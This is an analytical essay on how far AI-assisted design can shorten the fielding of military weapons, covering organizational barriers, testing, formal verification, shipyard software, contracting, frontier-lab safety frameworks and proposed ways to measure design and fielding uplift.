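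The Shadow's faults were also a design problem. Steckler thinks the Army needed a drone built to reduce the pilots' workload and to fly in the same weather as an Apache. AI tools might well have helped engineers design one, but faster design could do little when the Army wasn't asking for such a drone. The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots and set its requirements to fit that role. In 2016, the general in charge of the Army's aviation center warned that a larger drone force would start "taking away from manned platforms".

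### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight categories, using autonomous drones as his main example. He also considers what would happen to each category of obstacle in a total war with an equally strong opponent such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
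| Culture | The Apache and Shadow pairing | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | One office managed the Switchblade drone's airframe and another its munition | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress has kept the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone for over a decade | Probably among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Dependence on China for batteries, rare earths and simple chips | More factories, but continuing shortages of parts and expensive labor |
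| Testing | Testing takes up 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Faster, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration into units | New schools, airspace rules and radio frequencies for large numbers of drones | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots' waits for permission to fire grew from five minutes in Iraq to as much as an hour in Afghanistan | Faster, but commanders would still approve the use of force |

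Faster design would help most with the technical problems. Steckler doesn't estimate how many months each barrier adds, and several overlap, so his list can't show which one is the bottleneck.

Steckler's judgment about total war seems about right. In 1942, the United States set up a board with wide powers over industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already had more than two years to prepare while other countries fought. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and Steckler notes that engine trouble destroyed more of them than the enemy did. Even a finished weapon takes time to integrate. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months before they could use them to much effect.

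Smaller wars seem to lower the barriers less. US forces fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for several years before the Army and Marine Corps began serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. So if AI shortens design in peacetime, the United States shouldn't assume that a crisis will quickly remove the other barriers to fielding weapons.

### Inventions that mattered before doctrine was ready

Some weapons had a large effect before anyone had developed a mature doctrine for them. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, three weeks after the first nuclear test. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender, but few think the bombs were unimportant. Strategists spent the following decades arguing about how to use such weapons. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganized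 its divisions for nuclear battle, but it abandoned the new structure within a few years.

The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the nose of a shell that set off the explosive when the shell passed near a target. Previously, antiaircraft gunners had to estimate the shell's flight time and set a timer before firing. American work on the fuze began in 1940, and a US cruiser used it to shoot down a Japanese aircraft in January 1943. Gun crews needed very little new training because the fuze made their job easier.

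In both cases, the new device fit into weapons and units that already existed. The atomic bomb needed modified B-29s and one group of specially trained crews, who had practiced for months before the bomb was ready. The fuze went into shells for standard guns. Both projects had wartime priority, plenty of money and users who badly wanted the result. This is consistent with Horowitz's theory, since he rates nuclear weapons as expensive but requiring little organizational change. An AI guidance module for a drone that pilots already fly may be the closest current equivalent.

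Design was a bottleneck in parts of both the proximity fuze and atomic bomb projects. Engineers had to make radio parts for the fuze that could survive the shock of firing. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that their simple bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium, so they had to develop a much more difficult one. Better simulation might have saved them months. The uranium bomb's design was so simple that the United States used it without a full test, but first factories had to produce enough uranium. Production also mattered for the fuzes, since American companies made more than 20 million of them.

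Even devices like the proximity fuze worked best with other changes. In the summer of 1944, British and American gunners became much better at shooting down German V-1 flying bombs. They had proximity fuzes, new radars and aiming computers, and their commanders had just moved the guns to the coast. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fuze alone.

### Few cases and disputed causes

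Ding and Dafoe cite a 2020 review that found only 60 cases of military innovation in 73 books and articles. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of money, threats, leadership, industry and culture, especially when several change at once. Germany's tank forces, for example, fit several theories. Hitler supported them, as Posen would expect; ambitious officers built careers in them, as Rosen would expect; and the army had recently lost a war, which Horowitz says makes change easier.

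The causes of France's defeat are also in dispute. An essay in Small Wars Journal stresses the country's losses in the First World War, its debts and its small defense budgets. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier points to a 1928 law that cut military service to one year. French officers believed that short-term soldiers could manage only carefully controlled, defensive battles. Some historians put more weight on the decision to send many of France's best mobile units into Belgium and the Netherlands while the main German attack came through the Ardennes forest. With a better plan, France might have held out with the same doctrine, which would then look less foolish today.

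Hindsight makes the winning idea look more obvious than it was. An admiral who defended battleships in 1925 looks stubborn because aircraft carriers later replaced them, but nobody remembers most of the new ideas that navies were right to reject. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists stories about technology's role in past victories as one cause of American overconfidence in new weapons. Stories about stubborn generals can encourage the opposite mistake of believing that better organization would have been enough.

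Theories about organizations also risk circular reasoning. *Book Review* argues that Horowitz defines organizational capacity so loosely that an observer might infer it from the success it is supposed to explain. He also assumes that older organizations are more rigid, but an old one may have survived because it adapts well. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, critics argue that an organization's size would be a better measure than its age, at least for terrorist groups.

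Predictions are a better test. In 2018, Horowitz expected Project Maven to be fairly easy for the US military to adopt, because faster analysis of drone video didn't threaten any high-status job. He expected more resistance to swarms of cheap drones that could replace expensive crewed aircraft. Both predictions look right so far. Maven has spread widely, while Steckler calls swarming immature. But swarms also face technical problems that Maven doesn't, such as jamming of the links between drones, so their slow progress may have little to do with pilots protecting their careers.

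## Whether AI also speeds testing, production and purchasing

Armed forces change their habits slowly, but much of the other work that follows a finished design is paperwork. Engineers write test plans, shipyard planners schedule jobs, and contracting officers assemble hundreds of pages before anyone signs a contract. Language models can already do much of this paperwork, but they can't fly a test aircraft, weld a hull or approve a budget. Nearly all the large savings reported so far come from paperwork, so their effect on fielding depends on how often paperwork was delaying the other work.

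### Test plans and flight tests

Before a US Air Force test aircraft takes off, engineers have to write a test plan, analyze the hazards and define what data to collect. The Air Force Test Center's AI Flight Test Assistant (AFTA) drafts such documents from reference material that users upload. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that an operational tester used AFTA to draft a set of test measures, which had previously taken more than 20 hours. AFTA produced the first draft in under two hours and needed less than five minutes of the tester's time at the start.

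Engineers still have to check and finish every document, and Cloys gives no figure for how long that takes, so the real saving is probably less than tenfold. The saving also applies only to preparation. If AI cut the paperwork from three months to one in a test campaign with nine months of flying, the campaign would take ten months instead of 12. That is useful, but it wouldn't have fixed the shortage of spare parts that kept T-7A test aircraft on the ground.

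AI could save more time by reducing the number of flights. Testers usually plan a grid of conditions, such as ten speeds at each of ten altitudes, or 100 test points. After each flight, a statistical model can estimate where its predictions are least certain, and testers can fly those conditions next. If the aircraft's behavior changes smoothly between conditions, they might need only a fraction of the 100 points. Faster analysis also saves time because engineers often have to study one flight before they allow a riskier one.

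Both uses depend on good access to test data. The Air Force Test Center's *AFTC modernizes test with next-gen data ecosystem* describes the center's efforts to provide it. Published figures for flights saved on an actual weapon program are hard to find. GAO also found that Air Force and Navy testers rely on weapons programs to pay for digital tools, so programs with little money may go without them.

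### What a proof about software covers

Testing tries a program on some inputs, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again.

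Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of labor. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a million lines of weapons software would take about 2,300 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude produced them in a project with the firm Theorem and found bugs that people had missed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines, 5,000 times the length of the seL4 proof.

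The seL4 proof establishes a much stronger property, however, because it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The comparison with 20 person-years therefore exaggerates the gain, but the gain is still very large, and this is probably the most impressive use of AI in any stage after design.

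Proofs like these could save weapons programs a lot of time. Recent F-35 updates repeatedly broke functions that had worked before. If engineers had a proof for an important function, a computer could recheck the proof after every change and reveal some of these faults before a test flight.

But a missile's software could never crash and still steer toward the wrong ship. A proof can show only that the software meets its specification, so someone has to specify the right behavior. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, give an example of how this can go wrong in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI tool the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated the claim into formal language but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim became provable, because anything follows from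 an impossible assumption.

The formal model may also differ from the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a model of part of Etcd, a data storage system. Claude returned a model very close to a textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading AI models scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem largely avoid this problem because they concern the compiled code that a processor runs, but they still assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system.

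Proofs about code cannot cover many of the faults a weapon can have, such as the T-7A's leaky access panels or a battery that fails in the cold. The authority that certifies the weapon needs evidence about all of these too.

Proofs are most useful for narrow properties that people can state clearly, such as whether one program can interfere with another. In a 2010s project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers put seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter. Hackers with access to one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls. A similar proof might let an official approve a new planning tool for an older aircraft without retesting the whole aircraft.

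### Planning software in submarine yards

In December 2025 the US Navy and Palantir announced Ship OS, a two-year, $448 million program to bring AI tools to the yards that build and repair nuclear submarines and to up to 100 suppliers. The software combines data from separate systems to help people plan work and find the causes of delays. The Navy reports that in a trial at Electric Boat, one submarine scheduling task fell from 160 hours of work to under ten minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, material reviews that had taken weeks took under an hour.

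The scheduling task became about 960 times faster, but the contract has a more modest goal for physical parts. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that much of Palantir's payment depends on results, and officials gave the example of cutting one valve's delivery time by a sixth, from 12 months to ten. A foundry still has to cast the valve, and workers have to machine and test it.

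The two months saved on the valve could easily matter more than the 960-fold speedup in scheduling. If a submarine is waiting for that valve, it can be finished up to two months sooner. Faster scheduling helps when plans change. If a part arrives late, a yard that can reschedule in ten minutes can move workers to another compartment the same day, whereas they may stand idle if a new schedule takes four weeks. Faster scheduling saves no time if planners used to do the work while welders were busy with something else.

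HII builds submarines and aircraft carriers at its Newport News yard. In Defense One's *Task orders and bottlenecks* (2025), the yard's technology chief, Brian Fields, said that AI would direct everyone in its manufacturing shops by the end of 2025 and everyone working on its ships by the end of 2026. This is close to the first step in Forethought's forecast of an industrial explosion, when AI tells human workers what to do. But Fields was describing how many people would use the software, and the yard could meet both deadlines without building submarines any faster.

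Audited shipbuilding output is less encouraging. Oakley (2026) testified for GAO in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* that the yards were building Virginia-class submarines at a rate of one a year as of June 2025, half the Navy's goal. The two the Navy received in 2025 were each more than three years late. Within a year, delays to the latest destroyers had grown from 8–33 months to 22–58 months.

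Most of these figures come from before Ship OS started, so they can't show that it has failed, but they do show how long any improvement takes to reach the fleet. The Pentagon has invested more than $10 billion in submarine suppliers and yards. Brett Seidle, then the Navy's acting acquisition chief, told Congress that the sites receiving money had clearly improved but, according to Breaking Defense, added that "we're not seeing it yet on the tail end". A submarine takes many years to build, so deliveries would reveal little about a two-year AI program even if it worked well.

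The share of parts that arrive on time, or the hours of labor in each hull section, would give an earlier answer. But someone would have to collect those figures consistently, and Oakley found that the Pentagon had not taken important steps, such as documenting how it monitored projects, to oversee some of its most expensive investments in submarine suppliers and yards.

Some delays have physical causes. WorkBoat describes a GAO finding that 15 attack submarines will probably sit idle between fiscal years 2026 and 2030, partly because of earthquake-related restrictions at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard. Better software can improve the order in which submarines enter a dry dock, but it can't make the dock safe in an earthquake.

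### Automated plants, inspection and robots

The highly automated shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, failed, which is a good reason not to treat automation as evidence of output. The same caution applies to Arsenal-1, a plant in Ohio that Anduril announced in January 2025. Anduril forecast that the plant would make tens of thousands of drones and other weapons a year. It also expected to employ about 4,000 people, so even a very modern weapons plant needs a lot of labor.

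Inspection is a more promising use of AI in factories. Makers of solid rocket motors X-ray them for cracks and gaps in the propellant, and AI could examine the images in seconds. This could raise output quickly if inspectors are the bottleneck, but would change it little if the limit is the several days that propellant takes to harden or a shortage of its ingredients. AI could still help by linking faults to particular batches or machine settings, so that workers throw away fewer motors. Weapons manufacturers seem to have published few measured results for either use.

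Ordinary industrial robots are best at repeating one movement thousands of times, which suits making shells and car bodies. Submarine builders work in cramped compartments, fitting pipes and cables whose positions vary. Robots that could do this work reliably would relieve the shortage of welders and electricians and might shorten much of the physical delay. Current AI planning tools can only help existing workers waste less time.

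Introducing such robots would also cause some delay at first. The military requires new tests before it accepts a weld or a rocket motor made by a new process, as it does for a part from a new supplier.

### Was drafting ever the delay?

The Pentagon began offering language models to its whole workforce in December 2025 through a service called GenAI.mil. AI Directory reports that the number of users grew from about 80,000 to 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI had cut the time for drafting a report to Congress from about 200 hours to five. This saves staff a lot of time, but such reports rarely delay weapons.

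Contracting affects the schedule more directly. Before the US Army can invite bids, officials have to prepare an acquisition requirement package, which sets out what the Army wants to buy and how the purchase complies with the law. It can run to hundreds of pages, and a change on one page may contradict another. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) reports that new AI tools can reduce the work from weeks to hours or even minutes. Patrick Colleran, an Army acquisition official, called these packages the "single biggest muscle movement" before a contract award.

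In fiscal 2025, Colleran's office used one of the tools for just two contract awards, both for supplies. Wider trials began in January 2026. DVIDS, the military's news service, reports that an Army contracting brigade at Fort Hood has used AI agents since April to draft market research and descriptions of the work it wants done. People still have to complete the documents. Contracting guidance published by DVIDS recommends using AI to produce a draft that is 70 to 90 percent finished.

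According to *Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026), the Air Force Test Center expects a small, simple purchase to take 30 days, a negotiated contract without competition to take 180, and a full competition to take 240. Haroun runs Eudia, which sells AI for contracting, and estimates that its software could cut the average time at an ordinary contracting squadron by about 31 percent.

A 31 percent time saving on a full competition would be 74 days, or about 2 percent of the 11 years that major US programs have taken on average to reach initial operational capability (IOC). A program waiting for four such contracts in a row would save nearly ten months. However, the 31 percent is a vendor's early estimate for squadrons that mostly buy goods and services for bases, and a missile contract may be quite different.

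Much of the time before a contract award is spent on work other than drafting. Companies need weeks to prepare bids, and officials have to compare them. A losing bidder can also protest, which can pause an award for up to 100 days, according to TechInformed. Haroun also says that people requesting a purchase often can't explain clearly what they need. AI can point out gaps and contradictions in their request, which may prevent weeks of questions later, but they still have to decide what they want.

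Budgets and negotiations can delay even a contract that everyone expects to sign. In February 2026, HII was negotiating with the Navy over ten Virginia-class and five Columbia-class submarines. Its chief executive, Christopher Kastner, told investors that the company needed the deal by midyear to protect its production schedule. He couldn't say when it would happen, but thought that settling the 2026 budget and getting clarity about 2027 would help (Defense One, 2026). A language model could have sped up the drafting of the contract without bringing the signing much closer.

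Using AI to draft proposals could lengthen some competitions. If proposals become easier to write, an office that used to receive five may receive 50. Officials would need AI to help sort them, and the Army is already seeking tools for this. But each rejected company could protest, and a judge or auditor would expect a human official to explain the decision.

### Which delays AI can shorten

The table separates the delays by what causes them. Most real stages contain several of these.

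| Cause of delay | Examples | What AI can do now | What would shorten the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information work | Test plans, schedules, contract packages, proofs about code | Cut some tasks from weeks to hours | Quicker review and approval |
| Physical processes | Casting a valve, hardening propellant, flying a test | Put the work in a better order and find faults sooner | More machines and test ranges, and eventually capable robots |
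| Training people | Welders, test engineers, drone crews | Give instructions and run practice exercises | More instructors, or equipment that takes less skill |
| Political choice | Budgets, requirements, long-term submarine contracts | Compare options and estimate their effects | Agreement between the people who decide |

AI can already shorten information work, and it saves the most time where people used to copy and check facts between documents. These savings speed up fielding only if the document was on the critical path. This is probably more common in software and small purchases, which involve little physical work, than in submarines. Some information work also affects how long physical work takes. A better test plan can remove a flight, and a better schedule can keep a crew from waiting for a part, so AI will save some physical time even before robots improve.

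Political choices may be the hardest to speed up, because the delay often comes from disagreement rather than a lack of analysis. While marines in Iraq waited for mine-resistant vehicles, more persuasive estimates of the casualties the vehicles would prevent might have helped, but officials might also have set them aside along with other estimates.

### Weapons that need more tests because they contain AI

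A weapon that contains AI can take longer to test. Engineers can usually trace how conventional software will respond to a given input. A trained AI system may respond well to thousands of situations and badly to one that looks almost the same, and retraining it to fix one fault can change how it behaves in other situations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in April 2025 that the US military would have to overhaul its testing before it could use autonomous weapons. According to GAO, a plan by the Pentagon's operational test office called for new guidance on testing systems that contain AI. That office has since lost many of its staff.

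Flight tests of the X-62 VISTA, an Air Force research jet, illustrate how much testing it can take to show that an AI agent is reliable. In 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet toward another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 succeeded, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 89 percent of the time in similar conditions, according to the formula the GKN Aerospace researchers used. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent would take 299 successes in a row, or about 89 flights at the same pace.

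Simulation can cover many more situations than real flights can, and AI can search for the ones most likely to cause a failure. Testers still need real flights to check whether the simulated infrared images resemble what the sensor records through haze or against a hot desert. If engineers then retrain the agent, the earlier flights provide weaker evidence about the new version. If the agent changed every 30 days, the Pentagon's deadline for adopting the newest AI models, testers would need about 89 new flights each time to keep the same level of confidence, unless they could show which of the old results still applied.

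## How to measure the effect of AI on fielding

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much sooner a military fielded a weapon because its engineers used AI. Two ratios would make such measurements comparable:

design uplift = design time without AI ÷ design time with AI

fielding uplift = time to fielded capability without AI ÷ time to fielded capability with AI

Both times start when the military states its requirement, and the requirement and end point have to be the same with and without AI. Suppose engineers with AI take the usual 12 weeks but produce a drone with twice the range. The fielding uplift is 1, even though the unit got a better drone, so a study should report the extra range separately. The end point, such as "30 drones that a trained platoon can fly and repair", should also be hard to reinterpret later. For example, the Air Force brought forward the T-7A's initial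 operational capability partly by requiring less of the aircraft.

A study also needs to count the usable weapons a force has by a fixed date, because the two ratios say nothing about quantity.

### An invented drone project

Suppose a brigade asks a workshop for a small drone with a new radio, and the work goes through five stages, one after another.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | Uplift if timing stops after this stage |
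|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Parts | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Testing | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Approval | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

The design uplift is 8, and the fielding uplift is 12/8, or 1.5. Timing the same project only until the parts arrived would give an uplift of 2. Most published tests of AI design tools cover no more than the first row. Half a week of the four weeks saved comes from testing, perhaps because the design had fewer faults. Without that saving, the fielding uplift would be 1.4.

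Now suppose the workshop delivers 50 drones a week once training ends. By week 20 the brigade has 400 drones without AI and 600 with it, a gain of 50 percent. By week 52 it has 2,000 without AI and 2,200 with it, a gain of 10 percent. At week 10 it has none without AI and 100 with it, so the ratio is undefined. Researchers should therefore choose the date before they see the results, and report the difference as well as the ratio. If AI also made the drone easier to build, so that the workshop delivered 75 a week, the brigade would have 3,300 by week 52. The fielding uplift would still be 1.5 if it were measured to the first trained crew.

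The count should include only weapons that crews could use on that date. A drone whose radio no longer works against the enemy's jammers doesn't count.

### What AI developers test for

The largest AI developers already test their models for some dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

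| Developer | Dangers covered | Conventional weapons development | Examples of end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Covered in principle, but not tested for now | Significant help to people making and using such a weapon; AI progress at twice the normal rate |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Not listed | Help that lets a novice create a known threat; a new generation of AI models in a fifth of the usual time |
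| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Not listed | Help in set scenarios that adds to expected severe harm; AI progress well above its historical rate |

OpenAI is about to change its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1.

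Anthropic lists four fields where automated research could threaten international security or quickly shift the balance of power: weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, because it thinks that current models are probably strongest in that field, that their abilities there are easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. These priorities are sensible, but Anthropic's evaluations under this threshold therefore don't show whether its models already speed up missile design.

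OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. Two of these are that the harm must be impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and that it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Conventional weapons, which OpenAI doesn't discuss, would probably fail both, since states could already build missiles in 2021 and a rival usually has years to respond to a new one. But the military balance could still shift a lot over those years.

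Some of these thresholds describe usable weapons, but the tests mostly measure earlier steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, explains that the company's routine evaluations measure proxies for the danger. A high score doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold, so OpenAI also consults experts and other evidence. The framework notes that anyone seeking a nuclear weapon faces large physical barriers, such as getting the fissile material. So for most weapons, even the developers' own tests measure something closer to design uplift than to fielding uplift.

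Cyberattacks are an exception because an attack program needs no factory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Testing that ability comes close to measuring a finished weapon, although an attacker would still need access to the target.

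Engineers' productivity is easy to confuse with the speed of fielding, so it is useful to distinguish them. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its AI research threshold. It counts progress as doubled only if one year brings as much as two years did before, and it warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve this. In Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy's versions, the company says it clarified this because the earlier wording was ambiguous.

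### A trial that counted finished work

A recent biology trial is a good model for measuring completed work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and they judged success without knowing who had used AI.

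Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not significant, even though the best models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge. A study based on those tests would have given a very different impression.

Weapons researchers could copy several features of the trial. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one later. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them, which suggests that AI helped people make progress even when they didn't finish. That group also submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was about as likely as the group without AI to request the right ones, so speed at an early step can be a poor guide to the result.

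Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI rated its help lower. Asking engineers how much time a tool saves them is therefore a weak substitute for timing the work.

In comparing completion times, Hong and colleagues also included the people in the trial who never finished. On one of the easier tasks, growing cells, the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average by this measure. Researchers could use a similar method to include canceled weapons programs, which most averages of cycle time leave out.

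The finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold, because only nine people finished. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low rate. A trial that compared major weapons programs instead of people would need similar numbers, and there aren't 600 such programs to experiment on.

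We can't extend this result to state weapons programs. Hong and colleagues studied novices working alone for eight weeks, while a weapons program employs thousands of experienced people for years. A state can hire the experts that a novice lacks, so a lack of knowledge is less likely to hold it back. Its delays often come from factories, budgets and approvals, which the trial did not include. Experienced engineers might gain less from AI because they need less help, or more because they notice its mistakes. The AI models used in the trial are also more than a year old. The trial is therefore not evidence that AI makes little difference to missile design or, despite its modest signs of progress, that AI speeds up fielding.

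### Studies that weapons programs could run

A detailed time log would be the cheapest first step. Each program would record when each stage began and ended, when people were working or waiting, and why any work went back to the designers. In the drone example, the log might show that the two weeks of testing were three days of flying and 11 days of waiting for a range. A second range would then help more than an AI tool that writes test plans. The log should start when a unit first asks for the weapon and record which AI tools people used for which tasks.

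However, a log can't show what would have happened without AI. For that, researchers need a comparison.

A military could create a comparison group by introducing an AI engineering tool gradually. Suppose it randomly splits 24 program offices into four groups of six and gives the tool to a new group every six months. For 18 months, researchers can compare offices that have the tool with offices still waiting for it. Both sets of offices face the same budget fights and wars, so a general slowdown wouldn't distort the result much. Since well over a million Pentagon staff already have access to language models, the study would measure the benefit of the additional tool, not of AI as a whole.

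Shared bottlenecks could bias such a study. If the offices with AI finish their designs sooner, they may take the next free slots at a test range and push the offices without it further back. The comparison would then show a gain even if the range tested no more weapons than before. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by giving the tool simultaneously to all the offices that share a range, then comparing ranges. However, small effects would be harder to detect because there would be fewer groups to compare.

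Eighteen months is long enough to field drone upgrades, software releases and simple purchases, but not a new fighter. For larger weapons, researchers could match programs that use AI heavily with programs that don't but have the same type of weapon, equally mature technology and a similar budget. They would choose the pairs before knowing how the programs turned out. The best managers may also adopt AI first, which would make AI seem more effective than it is.

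Matching is also limited by the small number of programs. If the standard deviation of program length is half the average, reliably detecting a fielding uplift of 1.3 would take about 50 programs in each group, while an uplift of 1.5 would take about 20. GAO's latest review covers only 75 of the costliest programs, most of which started before current AI tools existed. Close matching would reduce the number needed, but a convincing result for large weapons is probably many years away.

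Expert forecasts could provide an estimate sooner. Before a program starts, testers, suppliers and contracting officers would each give likely dates for its main steps, with and without AI. Researchers can check only the forecasts for whichever case happens, such as whether a drone passes its test by March, and they can give more weight to the people who do well on those. Program managers shouldn't be the only forecasters, because they have a reason to promise early dates.

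In a tabletop exercise, people act out their real jobs in an invented situation. The organizers could hand officials, testers and manufacturers a finished missile design on the first day and ask what each would do next. They might learn that nobody has a contract for the motor, or that two approvals can't start until a third is complete. This is a good way to find bottlenecks, especially for weapons that don't exist yet. It can't reliably measure how many weeks AI would save, because the organizers have to make up the length of each delay.

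I would combine a gradual introduction for small weapons with time logs for all of them.

### Secrecy, changing models and foreign programs

Militaries have good reasons to hide their schedules, but they could publish ratios without publishing dates. An enemy couldn't work out from a fielding uplift of 1.5 for small drones when the drones will arrive or how many there will be. Outsiders couldn't check the figure either, so somebody with a security clearance would need to review the data. Similarly, Anthropic shows outside reviewers a nearly complete version of some of its risk reports, and they publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions were justified. Some work has to stay entirely inside government. For example, OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

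AI models change faster than weapons do. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026. That is quick for a trial of this kind, but those models are now well behind the best. A four-year weapons study would cover several generations of models, so it should measure the effect of continuing access to the latest approved tools rather than the effect of one model.

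Studies also need a fixed "without AI" baseline, because there may soon be few engineers who work without AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 for one of its thresholds. Any of these would work for weapons, but two studies with different baselines could report different uplifts for the same tool.

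Foreign programs are the hardest to measure. Outsiders can sometimes date a test flight, photograph a new factory from space or take apart a wrecked drone, as CSIS did with Russia's Geran. These methods can show that a country is fielding weapons faster, but not that AI is the reason it is doing so. Papers and patents show at most that the country's engineers use AI. Analysts will rarely have both kinds of evidence for the same weapon.

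An uplift measured in the United States may also be wrong for another country, because a country with spare factories and quick approvals gains more from the same tool. Suppose a foreign workshop needs the same four weeks to design the drone, but only one week for parts, one for testing and half a week each for approval and training. If AI cuts design to half a week, the total falls from seven weeks to three and a half. The design uplift is still 8, but the fielding uplift is 2, more than the American workshop gets even with its faster testing.

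### Design uplift as an early warning

Design uplift is a poor measure of military power, but it is worth measuring because it changes first and is much easier to detect. If completion times vary as much as before, a few designs in each group would be enough to detect a design uplift of 8. Researchers could get that result within weeks.

AI developers already use early indicators in a similar way. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement can be met by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging indicator is a fivefold speedup in producing new generations of models, sustained for several months. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it has time to respond before a model reaches those levels.

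A government laboratory could keep a fixed set of weapons design tasks, such as a drone airframe, a missile fin and a piece of jamming software. Each time a much better AI model appeared, engineers would repeat the tasks with it, and a workshop would build and test some of the designs. The laboratory would have to keep the more sensitive tasks secret, partly so that AI companies couldn't train their models on them.

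Faster AI-assisted design shortens the schedule most for weapons that spend most of their development time in design, as Amdahl's law implies. A sudden speedup in designing jamming software should therefore worry a defense ministry sooner than an equal speedup in designing submarine hulls. The ministry could respond by starting time logs for that type of weapon, adding test capacity or looking harder for signs of the same speedup abroad.

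Officials who hear that AI designs drones eight times faster may mistakenly assume that an enemy will soon have eight times as many, and spend money on the wrong defenses. A small speedup in design could also be falsely reassuring, because AI might be shortening tests or raising factory output instead. The laboratory should therefore report how many designs pass their first physical test and how easy the designs are to build, along with the time saved.

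The warning is more useful when the later stages are slow, because there is more time to act on it. In the drone example, the design is ready seven and a half weeks before the trained unit is. For a new missile, the gap would probably be several years.
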